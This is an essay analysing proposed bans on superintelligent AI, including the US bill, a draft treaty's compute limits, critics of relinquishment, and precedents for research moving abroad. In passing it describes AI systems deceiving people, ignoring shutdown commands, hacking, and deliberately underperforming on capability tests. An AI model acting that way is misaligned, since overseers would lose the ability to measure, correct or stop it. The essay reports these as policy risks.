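*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes both the British and American bills as responses to the fear that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control. Sobel's bill is even less likely to become law than the American one because he is not acting for the government, which controls nearly all of the time for debate. MPs often introduce private member's bills like his mainly to put a subject on the record.

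A British ban would still matter because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. It would bind the company's researchers there but not Google's staff in California. Like American legislators, British legislators would find it hard to define superintelligence precisely enough for a court, because nobody has ever seen one.

### Whether the American bill covers AI already in use

Besides superintelligence itself, the American bill bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and a company could not use such a system internally. Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI for What Tomorrow's AI Might Do*, published in the libertarian magazine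 Reason in November 2026, argues that existing models already have such characteristics.

The first item on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Schlangen points out that when the sponsors introduced the bill, they said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list. By the sponsors' own account, then, the bill would outlaw what leading companies are building now.

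Schlangen accepts that people could argue over what "greatly accelerate" means. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. Doubling the pace may or may not count as "greatly" accelerating it, but Schlangen notes that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

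The sponsors could argue that automating "the process" of AI research means doing all of it without people. That reading would probably exclude the leading companies' current work, because they still employ many researchers. A court might well prefer it, because the broader reading would cover any tool that runs experiments overnight.

That would not exempt current models, because a single trait is enough. Hacking is one of the traits, and it would be hard to deny that existing systems can do it, since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Roll Call lists three others: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the deception trait covers almost any chatbot, since a chatbot can write a convincing lie on request. Schlangen is right about the bill's reach, and these traits support his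 conclusion better than his own argument about automated research does.

The sponsors do not appear to want to eliminate all of these systems. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. According to their summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring a shutdown command, which implies that a company could repair a model and keep it. The company would have to possess the model while repairing it, so the ban on possession would need an exception. Developers also have no reliable way to remove a capability from a trained model and show that it is gone.

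The ban on possession could also affect the thousands of people who keep copies of models whose developers have published the weights. If one of those models can hack or deceive, each copy is a banned system. According to Schlangen, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. A hobbyist who didn't know what a model could do would probably not be criminally liable, but one who had read the developer's safety report might be.

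His objection in principle, that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, is weaker. Governments already restrict the ingredients of explosives and nuclear weapons before anyone is harmed, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the harm would leave nobody alive to prosecute. The bill's real fault is that its list covers nearly everything, though it could also be too narrow in practice. When Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles in 1994, it identified some of them by features such as bayonet mounts, so manufacturers removed those features and sold very similar guns. An AI company could likewise train a model to refuse when a tester asks it to hack, without removing the underlying skill.

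Casar has since suggested a narrower bill. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* in November that the next Congress should prioritize a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and that he thought some Republicans might support it. He would first need to define the term, which the present bill uses once and never explains.

### Capability or compute

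A limit based on capability would target dangerous abilities directly. It would prohibit a small, cheap model that could design a pathogen but allow a huge one that could only forecast the weather. Scher and colleagues would prefer a capability limit, but they chose a compute limit because inspectors can check it before training starts. Under a capability limit, a developer might learn that a new model was illegal only after training it.

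Testing a finished model is hard too. Officials could not safely test directly whether a system could destroy humanity, so they would have to infer the answer from narrower tests, and a capable enough system might deliberately do badly on them. A model can also pass every test and later become more capable without further training, because users discover better ways of prompting it. Under a strict capability rule, a legal model could therefore become illegal within months even though nobody had altered it.

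The American bill would require companies to submit plans before training began, which would help a little because the department could then refuse a project. But the officials reading a plan would need some early sign of danger, and the most obvious one is the amount of compute the company intends to use. A ban written in terms of capability may therefore rely on compute in practice.

The draft agreement defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction, which is about as hard to test as the second half of the American definition. Enforcement wouldn't depend on that test, because Article II presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. An enforcer would have to prove only how many operations the training run used.

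The limit is simple, but it becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would match today's runs of 10^24 FLOP after a little over four years. Someone with 16 H100s could then train, in a week and without reporting it, a model as capable as those the agreement now forbids. Sudden advances would shorten the time. The transformer alone cut the compute required about sevenfold, according to another estimate the paper cites. The Technical Body could lower the limits in response, but only if it learned of the new method.

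A limit on training also does not restrict models that already exist, and this gap has grown since 2025. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they let companies keep running existing AI because they judged that doing so would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. METR's estimate suggests that this is no longer safe to assume. If present models can speed up AI research, a company could obey every limit on training while its models looked for better algorithms inside a monitored data centre. Article VIII would make that research illegal, but it would be hard to detect. The planned checks include interviewing scientists and tracking where they work, neither of which would reveal what a model was doing.

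Scher and colleagues wrote that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, and that this would be more invasive. Inspectors would need to know what chips were being used for, not only that they weren't training a new model. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to grant that power from the start, and it would have to define forbidden uses of AI in terms much like the first item on the American list.

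A ban could combine the two approaches, using a compute limit to determine which training runs need permission and capability tests to determine which finished models people may use and for what. Both proposals already do this in part. The Technical Body could test models from the middle band and adjust its limits accordingly, and the American department would review systems before release. A small run that used a new and much better method could still escape both checks, because it would not need permission and its developer might never submit the model for testing.

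## The case that a ban is unwise or futile even if the danger is real

Some people who take the danger seriously think no wording would be good enough, though better drafting could fix many of the faults in these proposals. Some of them say a ban would be futile because somebody would build the forbidden AI anyway, leaving humanity in as much danger as before. Others say it would be unwise because it would stop the careful developers and leave the work to worse ones.

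Writers often claim that a ban would be both unwise and futile, but the two claims need different evidence and can conflict. A ban that nobody obeyed would waste public money and leave the AI race unchanged. Anyone who argues that a ban would leave AI to less responsible developers has to concede that some developers would obey it. A ban that eventually failed might still be worth having if it held for ten years and researchers used the time well, so an opponent who calls a ban futile has to show that it would not produce even a useful delay.

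Neither claim depends on doubting the danger. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, does doubt it, and objects, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." But many countries have banned human reproductive cloning, even though nobody is known to have cloned a person.

### McGinnis on military rivalry

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the American law professor John McGinnis replied to Bill Joy with a detailed early case against relinquishment. He expected computers to match the raw capacity of the human brain between 2025 and 2030. But relinquishment would require governments to enact specific prohibitions, so he asked which ones could work.

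McGinnis thought no major power would give up AI on its own, because military strength increasingly depends on computing. The United States had 10 Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007, and he thought robots might do most of the fighting within 20 or 25 years. If the United States gave up AI anyway, hostile states would have more reason to develop it, because their strongest competitor would have stopped developing it.

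McGinnis expected a treaty banning AI research to meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament. Iran and North Korea had shown how hard it is to talk a determined government out of a weapons programme, or to verify what it is doing. He thought AI research would be even harder to police, because a bomb requires large facilities and relatively few technologies, while researchers could pursue many routes to AI with general human abilities at a college or even in a garage. He doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents, because the research was so lucrative.

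He also considered Joy's idea of an ethical oath for scientists. Many would refuse it because they disagreed with Joy's forecasts. Governments would stop others from keeping it, and industry would pay well for breaking it. Even a scientist who wanted to comply would struggle, because nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will push AI forward.

McGinnis concluded that governments could not regulate AI research "without empowering the worst nations on earth". He wanted the United States to fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that would not decide on its own to harm people. Officials knew too little to write rules for such a system, or even to define it well enough to offer a prize. He therefore proposed that panels of computer and cognitive scientists choose among research projects, as panels at the National Institutes of Health do in medicine. The programme would start small and grow if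 it worked. If friendly AI kept a lead in computing power, people could use it to find defences against more dangerous kinds.

Like Joy, McGinnis underestimated how much equipment leading AI work would need, though he limited his claim to "current technology and current geopolitics". The comparison with disarmament is also too pessimistic. Governments would probably find it easier to forgo superintelligence, which nobody has, than to destroy weapons they already own, although North Korea would not forgo nuclear weapons even when it had none.

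### If the danger is real

McGinnis thought people exaggerated the existential threat. He argued that evolution made animals put themselves first, but AI would not be a product of evolution, so nobody should assume it would want power. He thought AI was more likely to be indifferent to human welfare, and that programmers could fix this by making the system weigh human values. He conceded that AI might develop a desire for power without anyone planning it, or might turn malevolent if it was bred in a tournament where each version advanced by defeating others.

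The modern case for a ban does not rely on malevolence, so his reassurance does not answer it. An indifferent system could still resist a shutdown, and nobody has the cure he assumed. If he was wrong about the danger, some parts of his argument are still much stronger than others.

Even if the danger is real, the argument that a ban would be futile mostly holds, because it depends on what governments believe about AI. If one capable government agrees with McGinnis that AI is a valuable weapon and that talk of extinction is overblown, it will keep building AI despite a ban elsewhere. If that government is wrong, everyone is in danger. The remedy would be to convince it of the danger, which would remove much of its motive to build. Yudkowsky and Soares are counting on this, but McGinnis did not consider it because he did not think the fear was justified.

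McGinnis's claim that a ban would empower the worst states applies mainly to AI that is powerful but still controllable, such as systems that break into enemy networks or direct drones. A hostile government gains from a powerful AI only if it can control it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds one gains nothing. A law that banned only superintelligence would leave the United States free to build controllable systems, but the draft agreement's limits on training would rule out many of those too. His argument against one country adopting a ban alone therefore gets stronger as the ban gets broader.

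Who built a superintelligence would matter a great deal only if control were possible but slow and expensive, so that a careful developer would do the work and a careless one would not. A law that stopped only the careful developer would then be a disaster. Both developers would succeed if control were easy and fail if it were impossible. How unwise a one-country ban would be therefore depends heavily on how hard control is, which nobody knows. Supporters of a ban tend to assume that control is close to impossible with present methods, while McGinnis assumed that it was fairly easy.

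McGinnis's plan to fund friendly AI is the weakest part of his case. The panels would choose projects that both advanced AI and provided safeguards. If the safeguards proved harder to develop than the advances, the government would have paid to bring the danger closer. Funding only safety research would reduce this risk, but it would not give friendly AI the lead in computing power that he was counting on.

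McGinnis also wanted AI soon because it could help people judge other new technologies. When industrialisation began, few people suspected that burning fuel might warm the planet. He hoped that AI would find such connections early and act as a "fire alarm" for nanotechnology, biotechnology and whatever came next. It might also improve forecasts of earthquakes and asteroid strikes. A ban on all AI research would mean a real loss of these benefits, but a ban on superintelligence would mean a much smaller one, because a system can model the climate or an earthquake without outthinking people at everything else.

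### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted relinquishment "at the right level" but rejected giving up whole fields, such as nanotechnology. He took the dangers seriously. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, wrote that he had helped bring them to Joy's attention, and Joy dated his own unease to the day the two men met in 1998. In public debates, Kurzweil often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible.

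Kurzweil argued that there was no single nanotechnology programme to cancel, because engineers in every industry were making things smaller for many different purposes, and this work led to nanotechnology. He also argued that the benefits and dangers came from the same research. He quoted Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who had argued that society could not keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. Kurzweil thought Kaczynski was right that the two were closely connected, but wrong to conclude that people should give up all technology. Halting progress, he argued, would deny treatment to millions of cancer patients and would be "economic suicide" for any country that tried it.

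His main warning was that abandoning a broad field would drive it underground, where it would develop without ethics or regulation, and terrorists and other irresponsible people "would have a monopoly on deadly expertise". On this view, the public would lose both its lead over such people and the experts who could defend it. For example, if law-abiding biologists stopped studying dangerous pathogens, nobody would know how to make a vaccine when somebody else released one of those pathogens.

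The warning about terrorists fits biology, where a few people can work in a basement, better than it fits present AI. The point about defenders applies more easily to AI. Most proposed bans allow safety research, but safety researchers need capable models to study. A ban would leave them with old models, while a violator might have a newer one.

Kurzweil wanted what he called fine-grained relinquishment instead of broad bans. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that engineers should not build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Another was a design in which a machine could copy itself only after fetching instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. He also wanted regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance.

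Kurzweil found the history of computer viruses reassuring. People had once feared that these self-copying programs would destroy the networks they spread through, but defences improved along with the viruses, and he put the damage at less than 0.1% of the benefit from computers and networks. He answered the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone by saying that society would respond far more intensely to something that did. But programmers got good at stopping viruses by studying thousands of attacks, and people might not get a second chance against a superintelligence.

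In AI, fine-grained relinquishment might mean forbidding systems that improve themselves without human involvement, while leaving most of the field alone. This is close to the "skinny bill" that Casar now favours. Even a ban on superintelligence is much narrower than what Kurzweil opposed. His objection has more force against Article VIII of the draft agreement, which restricts research into better training methods. A cheaper training method would help a hospital as well as someone trying to build a superintelligence, and the law cannot make the discovery available only to the hospital.

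The futurist Max More went further than Kurzweil. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect, and asked how they could stop every company, state and hidden group from working on Joy's technologies. He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy", and thought that enforcing it by coercion would make it a "frightening dystopia". Even a ban that stopped every dangerous project could be unwise if the policing it required led to a permanent tyranny.

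### Whether most scholars still reject a ban

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) reviewed proposals for dealing with the risk and found that most writers rejected broad relinquishment. Sotala and Yampolskiy also rejected it. They did not consider it viable because they knew of no general-purpose technology like AGI that people had given up for good, and saw no theoretical reason to expect AGI to be different.

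Some writers doubt that the precedents offered by the environmental writer Bill McKibben support a ban. China renounced seafaring in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, but China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. Western countries phased out the pesticide DDT and ozone-depleting chemicals, but both had reasonable substitutes, and AGI probably has none. McKibben also cited genetically modified crops, but American farmers grow them widely.

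Japan did not give up guns for good, but if McKibben's account is right, it largely did without them for about two centuries. A halt that long would give AI researchers far more time than most supporters of a ban are asking for. These cases therefore count much more against a permanent ban than against one meant to last until somebody finds a way to control AI.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also reported the views of the sociologist James Hughes, who expected a prohibited technology to move to other countries. Hughes thought that biological weapons, Joy's favourite precedent, were a bad example because no country had given up peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine research. A supporter of a ban could reply that this makes the example a good one, since the treaties prohibited the weapons but allowed peaceful research to continue. Hughes's stronger objection was that he saw no clear line between safe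 and dangerous research on AGI. The drafters of 2025 and 2026 have had trouble drawing one, which suggests he was right.

The survey still generally supported regulating AGI. It described an arms race as one of the worst possible outcomes and noted that many technologies had come under international regulation. But it warned that rules might fail if researchers thought the fears were overblown and obeyed only the letter of the law. It also recorded a disagreement over regulating hardware. Anthony Berglas had proposed outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing ones, but later decided that this could not work. Gwern Branwen argued that governments could easily regulate advanced chips because they came from a small number of very expensive factories. Miotti's case for a treaty relies on much the same fact about chip production.

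In his 2016 Slate article *Why It's a Mistake to Compare A.I. With Human Intelligence*, Brad Allenby, an engineer and ethicist at Arizona State University, called it "fantasy" to suggest that regulation or national legislation would stop or limit AI. He argued that companies in most industries needed AI to compete, consumers liked it, criminals would ignore the rules, and every major military knew it would need AI. He called it "a dangerous whimsy" to think that China, Russia and others would necessarily follow if the United States wanted to stop military AI research.

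Most of Allenby's economic examples, such as spoken directions for drivers, concern ordinary AI, which a ban on superintelligence would not affect. His military argument, which rests on the worry that other countries would not follow an American lead, is harder to dismiss, but events have complicated it. According to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. In the same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, so in this case the United States refused to follow other countries.

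Opinion among those who fear AI has changed considerably since the survey. In 2010 McGinnis noted in passing that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence considered relinquishment infeasible. This was Yudkowsky's organisation, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and published the draft agreement in 2025. Its leaders changed their position because they came to think that learning to control a superintelligence in time was even less likely than stopping people from building one, not because they had found an easy way to enforce a ban.

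The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement does not show that most scholars now support a ban. Hinton and Russell signed it, but most signatories are not scholars, and a petition does not record who declined to sign. The statement is also narrower than the broad relinquishment that the older writers rejected, so a person could consistently reject relinquishment and sign the statement.

The older claim was also imprecise, since it described a small literature with no count of who was on each side. Broad relinquishment of AI research probably still has few academic defenders. Nobody can say whether most researchers support a conditional prohibition of superintelligence without a proper poll, and some of the most eminent people in the field do support one. Anyone who now writes that "most scholars" oppose a ban should at least specify which ban.

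### Marcus and the long pause

Opponents and supporters of a ban now share much common ground. Gary Marcus (2026), for example, opposes the American bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* but accepts much of what its sponsors want. He thinks the country needs an AI agency, which he recommended to the Senate in 2023. He also says it may need a temporary pause, perhaps lasting "a number of years", until people have much better ideas about how to regulate AI and make it do what they intend.

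He rejects "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI" as too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thinks that measuring what an AI can do is harder than the proposal allows for, that authoritarians could manipulate the rules, and that the proposal focuses too much on hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones.

Marcus was responding to the sponsors' announcement, before they unveiled the bill. Still, "unilateral" is a fair description, because the American ban would not depend on the international agreements the sponsors also want.

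Marcus's fear of falling behind is harder to reconcile with his own position. If other countries kept going, an American pause of several years would also leave the United States behind, possibly by a lot, because the field moves so fast. The objection applies to any country that halts alone, whether the halt is called a pause or a ban. Marcus could avoid this problem by supporting only an international pause, and he says he is comfortable with a message in which Sanders called for a global one. But his own proposal does not require other countries to agree.

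The pause Marcus describes also has no end date. It would last until knowledge improved, so it could run for decades, like the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. The practical difference is that better evidence could end his pause without an act of Congress, which he objects would be the only way to undo a permanent ban. He found wording for such a rule in a passage by Anthony Aguirre, the chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, and suggested that Sanders and Casar borrow it.

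### Aguirre's conditional rule

Aguirre's rule, as Marcus quotes it, divides AI into two groups. Developers could go on making narrow tools, along with systems that they could reasonably expect to be "significantly below the current frontier" in writing software, hacking and acting autonomously. They could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after demonstrating "with high assurance" to a capable independent authority that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. (Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.)

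Aguirre's rule is a conditional ban, like the institute's 2025 statement, but it is much wider because it would apply to the next ordinary improvement in the leading companies' models. If no developer could satisfy the authority, progress at the frontier would stop immediately, even if superintelligence were still far away.

Aguirre's rule would also shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to show that its system was safe, with any doubt counting against it. To convict a company under the American bill, prosecutors would have to prove that its system was a superintelligence or had one of the listed dangerous traits. Because superintelligence is hard to define, Aguirre's rule could be the more effective prohibition, though Marcus recommends it as "less overbearing".

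A limit tied to the current frontier would not resolve Marcus's complaint about measurement. Somebody would still have to use the same imperfect tests to decide how close a planned system was to the frontier before anyone had built it. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means the frontier on the day the law passes, the limit stays fixed while other countries advance. If it means the best system anywhere in the world, a new Chinese model would automatically raise the level that American companies could reach without permission. That would ease Marcus's worry about being left behind, but it would let the least cautious country decide how much risk everyone else could take.

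Aguirre's rule differs most from the other proposals in how it could end. The 2025 statement and the draft agreement would each keep the halt in place for everyone until their conditions were met. Under Aguirre's rule, an authority could approve one system from one developer and refuse the rest. Marcus likes this because a high bar to aim for gives companies a reason to invest in safety. The rule would also allow developers to proceed in smaller steps. A developer that couldn't show a superintelligence would be safe might still have good evidence that a model slightly more capable than the last one was safe, and what it learned from that model could support its next application.

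The incentive works only if companies believe they can meet the standard. If they think they can't, they have more reason to spend money lobbying for a weaker authority. The risk would also accumulate with each approval. Suppose each approved system had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. After 100 approvals, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10%. "High assurance" would therefore have to mean a far stricter standard than regulators apply to most products, and nobody yet knows how to show that an advanced AI meets it. Until somebody does, an honest authority would have to refuse every application, and companies would find the rule hard to distinguish from an outright ban.

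Aguirre's demands have since become firmer. In his statement during the UN meetings of September 2026, he called on every country to require licences both before development and before release, and to make companies "guarantee" that their systems were safe and controllable. A guarantee is more than high assurance, and no engineer could honestly give one. He also wanted executives to face criminal liability if their systems caused significant harm. He asked for a halt to recursive self-improvement, with no option for companies to obtain a licence for it.

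One of his demands does address the objection that a ban would be futile. Countries would bar any company that could not meet basic safety requirements from their markets. A developer that moved abroad to avoid the rules would then lose its customers in every country that enforced them, whereas a ban on domestic research alone would let it keep them. The threat would be serious if the United States and the European Union both made it, but weak if only a few small countries did. It would have little effect on a military laboratory, which does not need foreign customers.

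## Would the research move to other countries?

Most opponents of a ban worry that the forbidden work would move abroad, and Aguirre's plan to shut unsafe developers out of foreign markets is a response to that worry. Their objection is that if some countries ban a line of AI research, enough of it will continue elsewhere for the world to reach dangerous AI at about the same time. Some researchers and companies would surely leave, but the ban would be pointless only if nearly all of the lost work reappeared in other countries.

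Suppose the countries with a ban do 60% of the world's work towards superintelligence, and half of that moves abroad. The world then loses 30% of the work, so what would have taken 10 years takes a little over 14. If 90% of it moves, the delay is only about eight months. This is only true if other countries keep working at the same speed. They might speed up because they see a chance to take the lead, or slow down because they can no longer learn from the countries that stopped.

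People who say the research would move may mean several things. Researchers can emigrate, companies can take their money abroad, and either can rent computing in another country without relocating. A rival country that never joined the ban could also take the lead even if nobody moved.

### How fast each part could move

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) says that AI needs algorithms, data and compute, and that the first two are easy to copy, share or steal. A laboratory in a country without a ban would already have most of the research published elsewhere.

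Researchers can move within months if somebody hires them, though they need visas and may have families who would rather stay. Leahy and Alfour list some who have already moved. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started a new company in Israel, LeCun started one in France, and several employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta returned to China. None of them was escaping a ban, and Sutskever's company also has an office in California, but their moves show that well-known researchers can find backers in many countries.

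Investors can move money in days and a company can register abroad in weeks, but its customers, most of its staff and its data centres stay where they were. The idea of shopping among governments has come up in the industry before. Leahy and Alfour quote a report in the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's early days, suggested starting a bidding war for the company among world powers, including China and Russia, though OpenAI stayed in San Francisco.

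New data centres take years to build, though fewer than one might expect. In the Malaysian state of Johor, the capacity customers had contracted for rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 by the summer of 2026, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing. A company that rents space in a finished data centre can start work almost at once.

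If American companies stopped AI research tomorrow, the Chinese company Moonshot and its domestic competitors would lead the field within months, using their own staff and without waiting for research to move from the United States. Caijing reports that Moonshot's model Kimi K3 came near the best American models in several evaluations and beat them in some areas.

### What happened when China banned cryptocurrency mining

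China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining provides the best data on how computing moves between countries. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips to guess the solution to a numerical puzzle, and the network pays whoever solves it first. Like AI training, mining needs many chips and cheap electricity. The Chinese government has more control over its territory than most governments that might ban AI research.

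Miners had begun to leave before the ban. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, used figures that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance had collected from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their earnings. China's share of the world's mining power fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. The government banned mining that June, and the figures changed abruptly:

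| Share of world mining power | Sept 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | About 0 | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | About 1.6% |

The 2026 figures come from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), published by the mining company Luxor. Luxor makes its own estimates, so the last column is only roughly comparable with the others.

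*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that October that the world's total Bitcoin mining power had fallen by 38% in June 2021. About a fifth came back in July and August, which suggested that some owners had shipped their machines abroad and restarted them. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) reported that the total had almost returned to its pre-ban level by late December and set a record in February 2022. The ban therefore set the network back by a little more than six months, plus whatever growth it would have had in that time.

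China's share of Bitcoin mining did not really fall to zero. Its reported share jumped to 22.3% in September 2021, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubted that anyone could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. It thought many miners had never stopped, and had probably disguised their location at first by routing their connections through other countries, then become less careful as the months passed. Ireland and Germany both had reported shares of several per cent in August, although the Centre knew of no significant mining in either.

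Five years later China still has about an eighth of the world's mining. Philpot attributes a recent decline to enforcement in Xinjiang. So the ban eventually removed most of the industry from China, which may be all the government wanted. But it did almost nothing to reduce mining worldwide, and an AI ban is meant to reduce dangerous research worldwide.

Kazakhstan's experience is more encouraging for supporters of a ban. It took in many of the departing miners, but after its power supply began to fail, the government raised taxes on mining and cracked down on unregistered operators. By mid-2026 the country had dropped out of the top ten. A government that welcomes AI laboratories might also change its mind, especially if its neighbours threatened sanctions.

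Bitcoin mining is easier to move than AI development. Each mining machine works alone, so an owner can spread a thousand of them across sites with spare electricity, whereas the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Miners also have a financial incentive to replace those who leave, because the Bitcoin network makes its puzzles easier when total mining power falls. Every miner outside China therefore earned more after the Chinese machines shut down. An AI company that lost its strongest competitors would gain customers, but it would also lose the published research and leading models it had been learning from.

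The most important difference is that nobody tried to stop the mining machines from leaving China or to keep miners elsewhere from getting them. A government that banned AI research because it feared extinction would have strong reason to do both with AI hardware.

### What happened to American stem cell research

The best-studied case involving researchers is the American limit on federal funding for work with human embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into any tissue in the body, but scientists destroy an embryo to obtain them. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could not support research on cells extracted after that day. The restriction lasted until March 2009. Scientists could still do the research with other money, so the restriction was not a ban.

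*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the effect of the 2001 US limits on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. It compared how often later papers cited the founding work on these cells with how often they cited early work on RNA interference, a genetic discovery of about the same age that the policy did not affect. American output was 35–40% lower than expected, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. After that, researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely by finding other funding, and papers with foreign co-authors suffered less than purely American ones.

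Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect on the total. They counted 1,847 papers on the cells up to 2010, and American scientists had contributed to 34% of them. That matched the American share of papers on RNA interference and was slightly higher than the American share of other stem cell research. The two results are compatible because the field produced only 42 papers in its first five years, so a steep early drop hardly shows in a count that runs to 2010.

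Much of the work moved within the United States. American states spent $250 million on the research in 2007, and California alone accounted for 30% of American publications. A federal ban on AI research would prevent such a move, because California could not fund work that federal law had made a crime.

Stem cell scientists do not seem to have left in large numbers. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) cites a survey by Aaron Levine, then at Princeton, in which the leaders of stem cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as those in other biomedical fields to have had a job offer from abroad in the past year. About 12% of them had offers both at home and abroad. These figures count offers rather than moves, and BioEdge's *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?* quotes the survey's warning that it recorded too few foreign offers for firm conclusions. About a third of offers to stem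 cell scientists were for jobs in California.

American scientists more often collaborated across borders. Almost 30% of their papers on these cells had a foreign co-author, according to Vakili and colleagues. They worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times as often in the comparison fields. An AI researcher under a national ban could similarly advise a foreign laboratory over the internet, unless the law forbade that too.

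Vakili and colleagues also provide a better test of a real ban, though they pay less attention to it. They classed ten countries as constrained, most of which made research on embryonic stem cells illegal while allowing other stem cell work. From 1999 to 2010, those countries produced 28% of the world's other stem cell papers but only 11% of the papers on embryonic cells. Germany produced 8% of the other papers and 4% of the embryonic ones, and Japan produced 9% and 4%. The restrictions seem to have cut embryonic cell research in the constrained countries by more than half. Countries with permissive rules produced 43% of the other stem cell papers and 54% of the papers on embryonic cells.

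Some of that growth was deliberate. Officials and scientists in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them a chance to make a mark in the field. This part of the precedent should most worry supporters of a one-country ban, because a country that announces it is leaving a field can alert others to the opportunity.

AI researchers might be more willing to emigrate than biologists were. They would face prison for continuing their work at home, while biologists faced smaller grants, and companies would pay them far more. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive laws helped predict which countries stem cell scientists preferred, but that China appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora. American AI companies employ many researchers who were born in China, so China's appeal to the diaspora could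 matter more in AI.

### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

AI research is already relocating on a large scale, although no country has banned it. The United States forbids the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, so Chinese companies rent those chips in other countries and use them over the internet.

Chinese companies can mostly rent chips in foreign data centres legally. Caijing explains that the American rules cover goods that cross borders. If a Malaysian data centre buys its chips lawfully and keeps them, a Chinese customer who only uses them remotely has usually broken no rule. The customer would break the law by hiding behind a shell company, by renting while on an American blacklist, or by shipping the chips to China. People in the industry told the magazine that many Chinese companies now train their models abroad, where the best chips are, and run the finished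 models in China, since running a model takes less computing than training it.

Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power, has about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. Under one deal, the technology company Tencent will use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia. If each chip does the work of about two and a half H100s and runs at 40% of its top speed, the cluster would perform 10^24 operations in two days, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow for any ordinary training run. The cluster would reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 in less than three weeks.

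Moonshot has also asked European data centres about Nvidia chips, mainly to run its models but also to train them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Some restricted chips have reached China itself, including those reported in Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

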